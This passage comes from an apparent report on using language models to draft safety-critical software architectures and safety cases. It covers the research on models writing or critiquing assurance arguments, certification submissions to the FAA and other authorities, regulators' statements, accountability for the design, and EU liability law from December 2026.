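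The process can also weaken the evidence. If reviewers read the model's explanation before checking the supplies, they may overlook more flaws than assumed in the table. Standards already rely on process evidence for systematic failures. Bucaioni and colleagues would treat every automated step as a possible loss of control unless its correctness can be formally justified. Such a justification would be hard to produce for a whole architecture.

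A sensible safety case argues mainly from evidence about the product and includes facts about the process where they affect how far an assessor can trust that evidence. The assessor needs to know if the model that proposed the structure also wrote the failure analysis, or if the engineers never compared the prompt with the current requirements. Using a model to propose the structure is not a defect, and authorship matters less as the product evidence improves. With the fault tests in the last row, even a 30% starting risk falls to 2.2%, although for ASIL D brakes that is still too high to ignore where the design came from.

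### Language models as authors or critics of safety cases

A language model can also write the safety case or look for weaknesses in it. In their May slides, *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) report finding 14 works on the subject. Seven proposed generating arguments or parts of them, six generating defeaters (reasons to doubt an argument), and four translating parts of an argument into formal notation. Some works proposed more than one use.

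Only eight of the 14 described a study of how well the idea worked. In some, researchers asked a model questions about the notation for safety cases, such as how many types of element it has. Graydon and Lehman point out that the answers are in online manuals. A model can correctly explain each symbol without being able to judge whether a brake is safe.

Other researchers compared a model's output with human-written examples. In one experiment, a model looked for defeaters to 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and the researchers reported that it completely identified more than half of the defeaters. Graydon and Lehman object that the human examples in such studies came from papers published before the models' training ended, so a model might simply reproduce them. They add that the examples were small academic ones that left out much of what real certification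 requires. They conclude that there is no evidence that the models' ability extends to full safety arguments in any field.

They also question what generated defeaters add. Some published examples are ordinary failure conditions, such as a loss of power, which a safety analysis should find anyway. Researchers would need to show that searching for defeaters finds more problems than the existing analysis, or finds the same problems with less effort.

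The expected savings may also be small. Cost was a motive in six of the 14 works, but Graydon and Lehman argue that most of the effort in a safety case is thinking, and a model mainly saves typing. Supervising generated text is also a different task from writing an argument, and nobody knows how well people do it. Graydon and Lehman want experiments on human performance, and comparisons with simpler aids such as checklists and standard patterns of argument. They regard the tools as experimental until researchers answer these and other questions.

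The slides include a small example of why supervision matters. A search for safety cases for "PES", presumably meaning programmable electronic systems, produced an AI summary that correctly listed claims, evidence and arguments but was about personal protective equipment, such as masks and gloves.

In his slides *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) asks whether AI would do any better. He distinguishes cases that are good because people struggled with them from cases that are good despite the struggle. If engineers come to understand a system through that struggle, a model that removes it also removes some of the benefit. He would have engineers justify using AI for now, but expects that they will one day have to justify not using it.

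*LLMs as Judges*, published later in 2025, starts from the more hopeful premise that models should speed up slow, error-prone work. Models have improved greatly since the experiments that Graydon and Lehman reviewed, so those results probably understate what current models can do. How well people supervise the models depends on more than the models themselves, and remains an open question.

There is a stronger case for using a model to critique a safety argument than to write one. As in design reviews, an engineer can check each doubt the model raises, but may not notice what is missing from an argument it writes. A team could sensibly write its own argument first and then ask a model to raise doubts about it.

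### What goes to the authority, and when

According to the FAA's *N 8110.120*, a company applying for a type certificate, which approves the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller, first submits the basic data available at that stage. It must later show compliance with all applicable requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the FAA certifies software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. An architecture approved for one aircraft is therefore not automatically acceptable in another.

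Under DO-178C, the applicant submits at least three documents about the software. The first, the plan for software aspects of certification, describes the system, the software and its level, the development process, the schedule and any unusual features that need the authority's attention. The applicant submits the other two at the end.

| Time | Document | What it should contain about a generated architecture |
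|---|---|---|
| Planning | Plan for software aspects of certification | What the model will propose, who counts as the producer, how engineers will check the output and why the tool needs no qualification |
| During development and verification | Design, review and test records, which the authority samples | Decision and provenance records for the sampled items |
| End of the project | Software configuration index | The exact versions of the accepted architecture files and the other items that define the product |
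| End of the project | Software accomplishment summary | Departures from the plan, unresolved problems and a statement of compliance |

Leaving the model out of the plan would be risky, even if the team intends to check everything and believes an unqualified drafting aid is no concern of the authority. If the authority learns about the model at the final review and does not accept that the engineers fully checked its output, the team may have to repeat the architecture review and every later analysis that relied on it. If the team had described the model in the plan, resolving the disagreement would have taken a few meetings.

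The FAA's roadmap recommends that early projects with AI in the aircraft use issue papers, which set out criteria for a single project. An issue paper could also record an agreement on an AI-generated architecture.

Car makers follow a different process. In countries that apply UN Regulation No. 13-H, the manufacturer of electronically controlled brakes gives documents explaining the system and its safety concept to the approval authority's technical service, and keeps more detailed analyses available for inspection. In the United States, car makers certify their own compliance without advance approval, so a regulator may see the brake architecture only after an accident or during a defect investigation.

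### What regulators have said

The FAA's clearest statement on AI in development is in its roadmap. The agency considers its existing rules general enough to cover companies that use AI, although the rules were not written with AI in mind. One research priority is using language models for software development, testing and traceability. The FAA thinks the models might do this work with more assurance than people do by hand, but warns that they can also invent material or miss criteria. In the longer term, a model might review all of an aircraft's compliance documents for gaps between them.

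That longer term may be getting closer. In November 2026, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said the agency was exploring AI to help certify novel aviation technology (Daleo, 2026, *Bedford*). Companies are developing similar tools for applicants. One of the ten systems that EASA selected for a competition in September 2026 helps engineers work through certification requirements, according to Ryan.

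The FAA's interim rules for its own staff are stricter about evidence. Employees must not cite generative AI as direct evidence or authority for a decision, according to AIN (2025). Under the FAA's *N 1370.52 Generative AI Tools and Services*, they must also check generated content for validity, accuracy and completeness before publishing it. These rules do not bind applicants, but if an applicant offers a model's answer as proof, an FAA engineer could not cite that answer as direct evidence for a decision.

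Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation commissioned a study from the safety consultancy Adelard. The study, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), describes the use of generative AI to write and test software as a particular concern. It also predicts that off-the-shelf products will increasingly contain code written by language models. The study is advice to the regulator and does not state the regulator's policy.

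The prediction also matters for architectures, because a manufacturer could unknowingly buy a component with a generated design. The brake team might ban language models from its own work and still receive a sensor whose software structure came from one. Purchasing contracts would need to require suppliers to disclose such use and provide the records.

The FDA comes closest to covering design tools in its guidance on production and quality software, described earlier. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software deals with AI inside the device.

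Public records don't reliably show whether regulators have already approved a product with an AI-generated architecture. A type certificate identifies the approved design and its limits, not the tools that engineers used to draft it. The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices covers devices that contain AI, so a pacemaker with conventional software and an AI-generated architecture would not belong on it.

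### Who answers for the design

The FAA's roadmap warns against treating AI as a human because this makes responsibility unclear. An AI system is "not accountable for anything", and the people or companies that design and maintain it are accountable unless the law assigns responsibility elsewhere. The agency wrote this about AI in aircraft, but the principle applies at least as clearly to an AI tool that drafts software architecture, because a model cannot sign a declaration, lose a licence or pay compensation.

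The signatory makes a formal statement to the authority. In the US, an applicant for a type certificate must certify that it has complied with the applicable requirements. When a European rail project involves a significant change, the company proposing the change must declare in writing that it has controlled all identified hazards to an acceptable level. An engineer who signs such a document usually does so for the company. Personal liability depends on national law. Knowingly signing a false statement is far more serious than an honest mistake.

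The manufacturer is responsible for the whole product. It chose to use the model, decided how much to check and brought the brakes to market. If the model's design included the shared regulator and nobody noticed, the manufacturer cannot transfer its responsibility to the authority that approved the car or the company that supplied the model.

The tool supplier's liability depends mainly on its contract. Providers of general-purpose models commonly limit their liability and tell customers to check the output. A specialist vendor that sold a tool for designing ASIL D brakes and promised that it detects common-cause failures would find it harder to avoid a claim from the manufacturer.

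### European law from December 2026

Locherer and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act classes AI systems that serve as safety components as high-risk and requires an outside body to assess them. A language model that proposed the brake architecture is not part of the brakes and performs no safety function in the car. On the most natural reading, it is not high-risk merely because its output influenced a safety-related design. The provider of a general-purpose model still has separate duties under the Act, such as documenting the model.

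The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, similarly requires outside assessment of safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". Conventional software does not meet that description just because a model helped design it. The manufacturer still has to meet the essential safety requirements. A product built to a harmonised standard, one whose reference is published in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers.

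The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, could matter more to companies that use generated designs. It covers products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026, while the old rules still apply to earlier ones. As before, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The new directive expressly treats software as a product and makes claims easier to prove in technically complex cases.

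Suppose a driver is injured when the shared regulator fails and both brake channels stop. If the driver presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the provenance and decision records. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court must presume that the brakes were defective. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect, a causal link or both, the court must also presume whichever of these the driver shows to be likely.

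Good records could therefore help either side. They might show that engineers examined the regulator and had sound reasons for their decision, or that a reviewer raised the problem and the team ignored it. A company might keep fewer records for this reason, but it would then have little evidence to rebut a presumption.

A manufacturer can avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states may restrict this defence, and it would not help with the regulator. An ordinary dependent failure analysis can reveal a shared power supply, so the defect was discoverable even if the team and its model both missed it.

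The injured driver could also sue the company that made the brake controller, because the directive covers manufacturers of defective components. A claim against the provider of the language model would be less certain to succeed, because the model was never part of the car and the directive's introductory text excludes mere information from the definition of a product. The driver could argue that the model is software, and therefore a product, and that its defect caused the injury. No court has yet had the chance to decide this under the new rules.

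A contract that limits the provider's liability binds the manufacturer but not the injured driver. If the manufacturer compensates the driver and then tries to recover the money from the provider, it will have to show which version of the model proposed the shared regulator, what information the engineers gave the model and what the provider had promised.
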